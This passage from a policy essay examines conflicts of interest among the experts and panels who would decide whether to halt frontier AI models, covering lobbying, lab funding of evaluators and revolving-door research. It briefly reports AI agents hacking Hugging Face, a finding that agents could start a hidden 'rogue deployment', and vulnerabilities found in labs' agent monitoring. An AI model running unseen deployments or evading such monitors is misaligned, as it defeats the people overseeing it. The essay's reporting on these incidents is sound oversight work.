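| Term | Before the panel verified AGI | After it verified AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue share | OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft | The agreement ends |
| OpenAI's confidential research methods | Microsoft has rights to them, until 2030 at the latest | Microsoft's rights end |
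| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to host its programming interface | Microsoft holds both | Exclusivity ends |
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Microsoft has rights through 2032 | No change |

A finding of AGI would thus have helped OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. But Microsoft's interest in avoiding that finding was weaker than the table suggests, because it owned about 27% of OpenAI. If each dollar that OpenAI stopped paying Microsoft raised OpenAI's value by a dollar, Microsoft would have recovered 27 cents of it through its shares. OpenAI's interest may also have been mixed, since declaring AGI would have freed it from a costly partner but might have attracted regulators' scrutiny.

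When OpenAI announced the arrangement, it did not name the panel members or explain who would choose and pay them, what evidence they would see, or what would happen if one had a conflict of interest. Some of this may have been in the contract. The lack of public detail mattered less than it would for a halt, because each company had the money, lawyers and motive to object to a panel that favoured the other. In a dispute over a halt, the developer would have the same advantages, but no company of that size would be arguing for the public.

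The panel apparently never ruled. In February 2026 the companies said the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. On 27 April they replaced the arrangement with one in which OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Verge both took the new terms to mean that the clause no longer applied.

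Two companies that could have hired almost any expert in the field thus eventually chose fixed dates and a cap on payments instead of relying on an expert's verdict. Laffont and Tirole's model suggests this remedy, since nobody has a reason to corrupt a finding that has no consequences. A halt law can use it only in part, because legislators could order a pause on fixed dates but cannot know years ahead when a dangerous model will appear.

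### How companies influence AI policy

Much of the pressure on a halt finding would come before the panel meets, when legislators define the threshold and officials choose the members. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture would look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about. The experts mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which issues policymakers take up) in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, the capture of academic research in 10, and information management in 9. Cultural capture through status and media capture each came up in 7.

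These numbers reflect the beliefs of 17 well-informed people, which is a small sample. They don't measure how often companies used each channel or whether it worked, and the interviews predate the incidents and proposed laws of 2026. The six channels are still a reasonable list of things to watch, and a check on panel members' shareholdings would catch none of them. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation of AI, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. A threshold set slightly too high would be a form of weak regulation.

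A larger project, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), looked at news coverage instead. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms of capture and searched for them in 100 articles. They took 25 of the articles from a pool they had gathered on capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The researchers found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

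The figure of 249 is less reliable than it seems. Two members of the team read each article separately, and on their first attempt they picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any instance they could not agree on. The choice of articles also mattered, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-picked articles but only 3% of those from Reuters.

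The list is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. It includes complaining publicly about unfair rules, making inflated claims for a technology and disregarding existing laws, including those on copyright and privacy. A company can break copyright law without steering a regulator. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs, so their total of 249 is not a count of captured decisions.

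They also recorded the arguments that accompany such influence, which are more useful for a halt law. The most common argument, found in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape came next at 15%, and appeals to the national interest were also frequent. A panel about to stop a leading American model would probably hear all of these in its first week, and they might be true, since halting a harmless model would hold back innovation.

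Election money influences the panel less directly, by helping to decide who writes the law. Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk gave 250 million dollars to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. They also report that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. Such money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. On the opposing side, Anthropic announced a gift of 20 million dollars in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

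These sums are small compared with what is at stake, and Anthropic now takes in 20 million dollars in less than three hours. Because both camps have money, legislators will hear more than one view, which Laffont and Tirole thought could help when the evidence is a matter of judgment. But developers and their investors fund both camps, and if they all came to prefer a high threshold, the rivalry would no longer protect the public.

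### Reasons to find danger too early

A law that stops dangerous models may win support both from people who want safety and from companies that want fewer competitors. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after the supporters of American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because the laws removed their legal competition for one day a week, and they had money to reward the politicians. The two groups did not need to conspire or even meet, and the Baptists may have been right about drink even though the bootleggers profited from the laws.

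David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to win strict rules that only it could easily meet. He says these rules would eliminate start-ups and freely available models (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation*, 2026). Doescher (2026) similarly argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that the company cannot afford a more competitive industry unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

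In a post on X in August, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He cited SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also wants stricter tests for the most advanced models than for the rest. On pacing, he would slow the very best models without constraining the companies that are catching up. He wrote that this would hurt the frontier labs' business interests.

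Amodei's defence works well for a law that stops any company once it reaches a certain level of ability, but it fails for a law that bans new training runs above a certain size and lets companies keep using the models they have already finished. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B. Under the first law, A reaches the limit first and has to wait, so B catches up six months later. Under the second, if A's best model is already above the size limit, B may never be allowed to build its equal, which would make A's lead permanent. An exemption for small companies would not help B if B is also large.

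Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also suspects Anthropic of self-interest, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Sacks. He thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but also that every part of the September plan happens to suit Anthropic, because the company was ahead and the plan would force its competitors to adopt testing and auditing it already had in place. Karpf remarks that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Sacks fears that a new agency would leave models waiting for approval while China races ahead. Karpf's concern is that the industry will be left to supervise itself, and he would prefer existing regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition, to enforce the law more aggressively.

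Karpf's claim that Amodei wants self-regulation is too strong. In June, Amodei had called for mandatory testing for the most serious risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving officials the power to stop or discourage the release of any model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the sequel to the September essay, Amodei (2026) went further. He outlined legislation with a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also opposed letting companies escape liability merely because they complied with AI law, and wanted states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and strongly agrees with both passages. A company that wanted regulation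 mainly to protect itself would be more likely to ask for a single weak national standard and immunity for anyone who met it.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His framework therefore leaves out the measure that might cost his company most. That does not make him insincere, since plenty of people with no shares in Anthropic hold the same view. Mowshowitz, who considers the company's safety standards woefully inadequate, says it sometimes, but not always, does the right thing against its own near-term interests.

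Developers can also profit from seeming dangerous. Axios predicted that critics would dismiss Anthropic's frightening scenarios as marketing, and an alarming test result may impress customers and investors. Developers can benefit from this publicity now because a capability determination has only mild legal consequences. If the same result would stop a developer's next model, the developer would much prefer a low score. Companies that cooperate with evaluators today might therefore stop cooperating under a halt law.

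Groups that study AI danger have an interest in finding it. An alarming result brings them attention and grants and suggests that they were right, while several years of reassuring results might force some of them to close. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Birhane and colleagues tried to measure this bias, because both studied the influence of industry. These groups have far less money at stake than a developer does, but a researcher whose salary depends on the next grant may feel just as much pressure.

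Anthropic's new wealth complicates the position of groups that study the dangers of AI. Its seven founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price. A new company fund, staff pledges and company matching gifts could together provide $156 billion for charity, Inquisitr reports. If some of this money pays for AI safety research, which seems likely given the founders' interests, these groups will have more to spend when Anthropic's shares rise. A halt finding against Anthropic might prove them right but also reduce their funding.

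### Pressure from the White House

In June 2026 the press reported that the American government had ordered its own testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. North Carolina senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials, asking them to let the centre continue its work and publish its research as far as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

The case for secrecy rests on national security. Order 14409, signed earlier that month, let the NSA's director decide when to share the results of the government's secret hacking tests with developers and researchers. Budd accepted part of the reasoning. He wrote that foreign adversaries might steal the technology or disrupt American systems by feeding models malicious instructions or corrupted data. A report that explained how a model broke into a power company's network could help an attacker, though one that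 gave only the verdict would help far less.

Budd argued for openness partly because other researchers build on published results, and partly because the centre had publicised the weaknesses of Chinese models. Both evaluations he cited concerned the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The second argument was a shrewd one to put to a White House concerned with American leadership, but it points to another source of bias. If politicians value a testing body for showing that Chinese models are worse, its staff have a reason to judge American ones generously.

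By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre's reports had stopped. In November, two former officials added to the concern by telling the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry, according to the AP story, carried by ABC News. Both former officials spoke anonymously, and the story gives no example of a changed finding. But because the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders would have little chance of noticing a change.

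Others welcome the arrangement because it might bring the centre more prominence and money. CAISSI receives 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and roughly what Anthropic spends on operations every 75 minutes. With so little money, it may have to rely on developers for computing and explanations, so a larger budget could make it more independent of the industry even as it became less independent of the president. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It therefore does not appear to be trying to weaken the centre by underfunding it, though a developer may well prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator with the power to stop it.

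Funding obtained through the White House would leave the centre vulnerable whenever the White House disliked a result. Its leadership is already insecure. Collin Burns lost the director's job within days of his appointment in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. An acting director would need courage to issue a halt finding that the president thought would give China the lead, or to clear a model from a company that the president wanted to punish. Congress could give the director a fixed term and fund the centre directly for several years at a time, so that it would not need the president's favour to pay its staff.

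## The small pool of qualified experts and its ties to AI companies

Almost nobody outside a handful of companies learns how to build the most advanced AI models. A university group can train a small model and study it closely, but it cannot practice on a training run that costs billions of dollars. It also never sees the failed attempts, internal tools and unreleased versions from which a lab's staff learn what to look for. The labs decide which outsiders may examine an unfinished model. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel writes that the necessary expertise lies almost entirely within the companies that regulators are supposed to oversee.

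The pool of experts is larger for some questions than for others. If a law stops models that can hack into power stations, a government can ask its own security services, which employ people who know how to do that. If the law concerns biological weapons, it can ask university biologists. The pool is smallest for a law about automating AI research, because AI labs employ the people who best understand that work. The capability legislators choose as the threshold therefore affects how many conflicts of interest the panel is likely to have.

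Governments find it hard to hire from this pool, which von Knebel attributes to higher private pay. The ordinary pay scale for American civil servants stops a little below $200,000 a year. Lab staff receive shares as well as salaries, and at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, a 0.001% stake in Anthropic is worth $13 million. If each expert cost $400,000 a year in salary and overheads, CAISSI's $10 million a year would pay for 25 experts, with nothing left for computing.

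Non-profit evaluators can pay more than that, though they have no shares to offer. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". It can afford them because donors committed about 71 million dollars to it in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates. That is seven times CAISI's annual budget. METR is still small. Its website names 27 technical staff and six operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff.

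### How each kind of tie could affect a judgment

Labs pay many employees partly in shares, or in options to buy shares later at a price set in advance. These vest over time, meaning the employee owns them after working for a certain period. The usual way to remove the resulting conflict of interest is to sell the shares, but an expert may be unable to sell even vested ones. A private company's shares have no open market, and a company that goes public usually bars its staff from selling for some months afterward. An expert who left a lab in the spring to join a panel might therefore still own $13 million of shares on the day of the vote, and she would lose $1.3 million if a halt finding lowered the share price by 10%.

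Stock options can strengthen the incentive. Suppose an expert's options let her buy shares at $90 when the market price is $100. A 10% fall in the price would wipe out her entire gain. Promising to donate the money doesn't remove the conflict, because the loss would fall on charities that she chose and presumably cares about.

Consulting fees and research grants usually involve less money, but they come up for renewal. A professor who wants another grant from a lab next year, to pay for two doctoral students, may avoid annoying the lab even if nobody there threatens her. Free computing works the same way, and it may matter more than cash to a research group that could not otherwise afford to run large experiments.

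Donors who own shares in a lab indirectly influence an evaluator they fund. Suppose a donor has 10 billion dollars, keeps 70% of it in one lab's shares, and gives an evaluator 5 million a year. A finding that cut the share price by 10% would reduce the donor's fortune by 7%. If the gift shrank in proportion, the evaluator would lose 350,000 dollars, which an organisation with METR's recent income would hardly notice. Losing the whole gift because the donor disliked the finding would matter more. But many people fund AI safety research because they fear AI, and they might reward an alarming report, so the direction of the pressure depends on the donor's opinions as much as on the shares.

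A spouse's shares are household money, so they give an expert the same financial interest as the expert's own shares would. A spouse's position can matter even without shares. An investigator whose husband helps to run the company may dread publishing something he would have to answer for. She may also be harder on the company than a stranger would be, after years of hearing him worry about it. Friendship mainly affects what experts believe, as Kwak argued of bank regulators.

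Shared offices create and sustain such friendships. People who eat lunch with lab employees hear the lab's explanation of an odd result early and in a relaxed setting. They also hear complaints, and an evaluator might learn more from a remark about a monitoring tool that nobody has fixed than from an official briefing. Separating the two groups completely would therefore cut off useful information.

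Evaluators would still depend on AI companies for access to models even if they had no shares, friends or donors in the industry. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. If one of the four refused next time, METR could not replace that access as it could replace a lost donor, because only the company itself can open up its unreleased models. METR concluded in that study that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. That finding was unflattering to the companies, so dependence on access did not prevent METR from publishing unwelcome conclusions. It could still have affected how strongly METR worded them, or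 which questions it agreed to leave out.

### The European panel

The EU's scientific panel shows that a government can recruit experts mainly from outside the labs. Von Knebel recalls that an earlier EU expert group on AI had only four ethicists among its 52 members, and that one participant complained of its "extreme industrial weight". This time the European Commission gave companies places on a separate body, the Advisory Forum, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The scientific panel is mostly academic, and its rules exclude anyone who currently works for or has a contract with an AI provider.

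The Commission also accepted at most three nationals of any one country, and only two members are American. Because most frontier developers are American, the limit probably reduced the number of members with lab experience.

The EU AI Act Scientific Panel was recruited from across Europe, but many of its members have academic ties to one another. Three belong to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, and two more used to, according to the University of Cambridge. One of the three, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chairs the panel. *Selected to serve on the EU AI Act Scientific Panel*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, lists three other members. Ten belong to ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers. These ties give nobody a financial reason to favour a lab, but they make members more likely to share assumptions about how dangerous AI is, whether they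 consider the risk high or low.

The best evidence of the members' links to companies would be their declarations of interest, which the European Commission publishes in one document with their biographies. The table is based instead on the members' public careers, so it gives only a minimum count. It includes members who have ever held a job at a frontier developer or at an organisation that tests models for developers. It excludes grants, unpaid advice, shares and family ties, because a public career does not reveal them.

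| Tie | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Former job at a frontier developer | Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton (OpenAI), Karl Tuyls (Google DeepMind) | At least 3 |
| Present or past job at an organisation that tests models for developers | Hjalmar Wijk (METR), Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix (Apollo Research), Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) | At least 4 |
| Shares in a frontier developer | Careers do not show this | Unknown |

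That makes at least seven of the 60, or about 12%. MATS's *Michael Chen* describes a former METR employee who now advises California's emergency services office on AI incidents. He is probably the American of that name on the panel, which would make eight. The rule leaves out people such as Mantas Mazeika, who works at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (CAIS, 2026). A rule that also counted research grants from labs would probably include many of the academics.

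Seven people cannot outvote 53, but they may have more influence than their number suggests. If the panel has to decide whether testers drew out everything a model could do, the many members who have only read about such tests may sensibly defer to the few who have run them. Those few are also the most likely to know the developer's staff. A count of conflicts across the whole panel can therefore understate their effect on a decision that depends on this one technical point.

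Wijk is an example of how many roles one person can have in this field. He was one of the METR staff who investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices. He also sits on the panel, and some of its members later suggested questions for the EU's own inquiry into OpenAI. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI. Wijk's knowledge would make him one of the most useful people in Europe to consult about the incident, but if the panel had to judge how thorough the outside investigation was, he would be judging his own work.

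The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, regards the academics as part of the problem. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that AI providers have spent years funding think tanks and universities to influence regulators, and that the Commission will find conflicts on the panel impossible to manage. "Impossible" is too strong, since some professors probably have no industry grants and the declarations can help to identify them. ICCL is more persuasive when it warns that providers will successfully challenge the Commission's decisions in court if the panel is not objectively impartial. A developer would have good reason to search the declarations for a member with ties to a rival, or to a group that campaigns against AI, and ask a judge to set aside a halt because of those ties. The judge might then overturn a decision based on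 a correct finding, even if the conflict changed nobody's vote.

### The dispute over METR

METR became the main target of such criticism in September 2026, after it investigated the Hugging Face incident. Two of its employees, Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and a contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They wrote in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. The 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

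Two weeks later, Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that he is married to one of the lead outside investigators. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

The dates support METR but do not fully answer the criticism, because companies seldom choose a board member in two weeks, and an expected tie can affect judgment as much as an existing one. METR's reply does not settle whether Christiano and OpenAI were discussing the board seat during the investigation or, if they were, whether his wife knew. There is no public evidence that the relationship changed the analysis.

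The direction of any bias is also unclear. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined the board's safety committee in the hope of changing that. In November he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said that labs should immediately stop some of their work on algorithms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). An investigator who shared these views would be more likely to exaggerate the danger than to hide it. However, board members who want to reform a company also care about its reputation, and readers of the analysis cannot tell how these motives balance out.

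*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges credits METR with candour but argues that the disclosure proves it is not independent. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would have to step aside, and Gyges argues that METR should be held to the same standard.

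Gyges thinks it is indefensible to compare embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors who work inside banks, as Amodei did. Bank supervisors have government authority, whereas Anthropic could ask METR to leave. Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people, few of whom work directly on evaluations, could keep track of a company with thousands of employees.

The staffing objection has force, though METR's list of 27 technical staff suggests that the relevant group is larger than Gyges allows. METR's own people have partly conceded the complaint about authority. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit or meaningful oversight, because it had no right to disclose what it found. Its position has since improved, and it will publish the results of its work inside Anthropic, according to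 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) still worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" had run ahead of the science. She noted that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An auditor without such methods has to rely on judgment, which is where personal ties do the most damage.

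### Who pays METR, and what the donors own

METR has taken no money from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. It does use what it calls "significant" free tokens (the units of text by which labs charge for using their models). Gyges objects that tokens are worth money. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* noted on the forum LessWrong that METR used about $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's expense for the Hugging Face investigation. That is about 0.6% of the $71 million that donors had recently promised METR, so it could have paid for the tokens itself. One reader made the more serious point that METR's access to future incidents depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill.

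The argument about donors is harder to settle. Gyges focuses on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. It once funded the organisation from which METR split off, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this tie, but adds that $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

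METR's published list of donors does not include RAND or Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others" and gives no amounts, so it cannot confirm or refute the claim. It does include two other funders with links to Anthropic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences. Jaan Tallinn supplies much of the first one's money, and Eric Schmidt co-founded the second. Anthropic named both men, along with Dustin Moskovitz, among the investors when it announced its first large funding round in 2021. METR's ban on gifts from lab employees does not cover investors, who may own far more of a company than most of its staff do.

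Neither document shows what these men own today. Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, is a main source of Coefficient Giving's money. In a post on X, Bass (2026), a fierce critic of Anthropic, put the foundation's stake in the company at more than $7.7 billion. This is unconfirmed, but American private foundations have to file public tax returns that list their investments, so readers can check the figure there before relying on it. Bass also wrote that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", which is false in any ordinary sense. A donor's investment in Anthropic doesn't make Anthropic METR's employer, though it is a reason for caution.

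Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, is in a similar position to METR. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists 22.7 million dollars from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. Publishing the amounts at least lets outsiders work out how much Epoch AI depends on one donor. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks the organisations that commission its tests to pay a market price, so it depends less on donors and more on customers. It also refuses any fee that depends on the result and recuses staff who have a financial interest in the company.

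In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extended the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. In November the forum had called on frontier developers to use evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman mapped its members' links to AI companies and to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has given heavily to AI safety. He found billionaires who both invest in AI companies and fund charities, charities that set up evaluators, and people who move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of Guidelight, a member organisation, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

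He then applied METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. He asked readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that the evaluators had names like "Cleaner Futures". Most people would be suspicious. But the comparison is incomplete, because some people who own shares in AI companies also fund warnings that AI might kill everyone, while few charities funded by oil investors say the same about oil.

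Bak-Coleman anticipated the reply that donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former lab employees have sold their shares. He answered that he was criticising the structure and how it looks to the public, regardless of what any individual has done. That is a fair point about legitimacy but a weaker reason to disbelieve a particular report, since his map shows who could influence whom and does not compare any finding with what an unconnected evaluator would have found. People involved in the forum responded by sending him its independence standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman objected in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

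### Why insiders may still be the better testers

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former lab employees are well suited to evaluating models. The first claim is surely true, and there is nothing sinister about it. When a technology is new, the people who understand it are mostly the people who built it, and they tend to have studied, worked and sometimes lived together. In ten years there may be testers who have never met a lab's founders, but a panel that has to decide within weeks can't wait for them.

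People from within this close-knit field have found faults that AI companies' own teams missed. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research did much the same at OpenAI, with similar results. But nobody gave the same task to equally skilled outsiders, so the results don't show that only insiders can do this work.

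Outsiders may also notice what insiders take for granted. Eric Syphard, who heads AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations fail to measure how often models create software vulnerabilities, or how much their answers vary with the prompt. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so he has an interest too. The more unusual suggestions also rely on people with ties to AI companies. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, but these reviewers would have a strong motive to find fault as well as plenty of expertise. A former adviser to President Trump suggested the programmer John Carmack, who founded an AI company in 2022.

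A tester's conflict of interest is most dangerous when she reports that a model cannot yet do something, which is also the finding that lets the developer carry on. If she gets a model to carry out a week of AI research unaided, she can hand over the logs and another team can repeat the test, so her shares and friendships make little difference. If she reports that the model failed, others have to trust that she gave it good tools and enough time, and that she did not stop trying early because she wanted it to fail.

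## Moves between regulated companies and the bodies that judge them

An expert who owns no shares in a developer may still hope to work for it later. That hope can make her lenient, because she does not want to annoy a future employer. It can also make her tougher, because a lab that wants to find flaws in its models will look for a tester who has already found some. Exposing flaws in one company's model may therefore help her get a job at another.

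The official might also write complicated rules. If she designs a 300-page testing procedure that few people understand, every developer will want her help with it. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) discuss this idea as "regulatory schooling" in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. The public would suffer from the needless complexity, even though the official looked strict.

An official's wish to please a developer she might later work for and her wish to impress its rivals can nearly cancel out. Suppose a job at a lab would pay her 2 million dollars more over four years than she could earn elsewhere. Voting to halt developer A's model cuts her chance of a job at A from 20% to 5%, which costs her 300,000 dollars on average. But her skilful testing raises her chance of a job at one of A's rivals from 10% to 20%, which is worth 200,000 dollars, so her net loss is 100,000.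 If her work had raised that chance to 30%, she would have gained 100,000 dollars.

A past job is different because the official has already been paid. She may feel loyal to her old colleagues or resent the way they treated her. She also knows how the company works, which makes her a better judge of its explanations.

### Officials who went easy on future employers

The most convincing evidence of leniency comes from the American patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, followed just over a million patent applications and matched the examiners who decided them with the firms that later hired those examiners, nearly all of them law firms that file applications for inventors. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so an examiner cannot choose easy applications from a firm she likes. But she and the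 law firm know each other's names, and her supervisor rarely checks her decision closely.

Departing patent examiners were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant an application from a firm that later hired them than one from another firm, a relative increase of 12.6 to 17.6%. The average application had a 63% chance of success. Examiners also usually make applicants narrow their claims, which adds about 65 words to the shortest claim. The increase was 12 to 14 words smaller when the applicant later hired the examiner. An official can therefore favour a firm without changing the verdict, and an AI panel could do the same by softening the wording of a finding.

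Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether examiners were lenient towards firms they later joined simply because they thought highly of those firms. They compared each examiner's treatment of her future employer with her treatment of other firms. Someone who took a job in Chicago had probably wanted to work there, so they also looked at other law firms in the future employer's postal district, and found at least half as much leniency towards them. The gap in favour of future employers averaged about 7 percentage points in years of weak private hiring and 16 in years of strong hiring. Departing examiners also favoured firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.

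The extra patents seem to have been weaker. Later patents cited them 21 to 27% less often, although citations are only a rough measure of an invention's quality. Yet across all their work, departing examiners granted patents that received 6 to 9% more citations than their colleagues'. They may have been better than average at the job except when a possible employer was involved, so a rule that kept such people out of the patent office could make its decisions worse overall.

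All of this can happen without a secret deal, because an examiner may only want to avoid upsetting someone she will soon ask for a job. DeChiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, but an official can learn what pleases an industry by watching which of her colleagues it hires.

Credit analysts offer a closer parallel to AI, because they often move to a company they have rated. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) used other agencies' ratings as a benchmark. If an analyst's agency already rated a company above the benchmark, only a widening of that gap before the analyst went to work there counted as inflation. They found inflated ratings for future employers but no sign of inflation for the other firms those analysts rated. The effect was modest,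 at roughly 10% of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

Elisabeth Kempf studied ratings of complex securities and found that analysts who left for industry were more accurate than their colleagues, except on securities underwritten by their future employers, where they did no better. According to ProMarket, she also argues that analysts rarely rate a future employer before they move. Experts who move to a frontier AI company would often have judged it first, since only a few companies build frontier models and a panel would probably judge all of them.

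The newest large study, *From Prosecutor to Partner* (Miller and Curry, 2026), traced the careers of 1,053 federal prosecutors who had handled 1,588 corporate cases since 2001. It counted an outcome as lenient if the company avoided both a guilty plea and a trial, for example because prosecutors agreed not to bring charges. The chance of a lenient outcome was 30% for most prosecutors and 37% for those who later went straight into private practice. The difference was clearest when a large law firm defended the company. An experienced prosecutor earns at most about $190,000 a year, while a partner who shares in the profits of a top firm earns about $1.9 million.

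Prosecutors' offices do not assign cases at random, so prosecutors who later left may have received cases that deserved more lenient treatment. Miller and Curry still found leniency after controlling for the type of case, the district and each prosecutor's experience, but they do not claim to have shown that ambition caused it.

### Officials who became tougher, and those who only moved

The prospect of a later job seems to have made lawyers more aggressive at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured aggressiveness by the damages the SEC collected, whether it brought in criminal prosecutors, and whether it charged the chief executive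 personally.

About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had got the toughest results. A lawyer bound for a firm at the 75th percentile of this specialisation won 28% more in damages than a lawyer bound for one at the median. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were also about 7% more likely. Good lawyers who joined other kinds of firm were not similarly tough, which is evidence against the explanation that the best lawyers won more and received more job offers.

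The pattern had exceptions. Lawyers based in Washington, who had easier access to senior officials, got weaker results on some measures if they were heading for specialist firms. So did lawyers who joined firms with many former SEC staff. The data also begin only once the SEC has filed a civil case, so a lawyer who persuaded her colleagues to drop an investigation would not appear in them. Michael Smallberg of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) raised this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. He had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before any case reached litigation.

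deHaan and colleagues also looked at lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms, and found no systematic difference in their results. That is some reassurance about past employment, but it rests on only 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case. Loyalty in some lawyers and zeal in others could also have cancelled out in the average.

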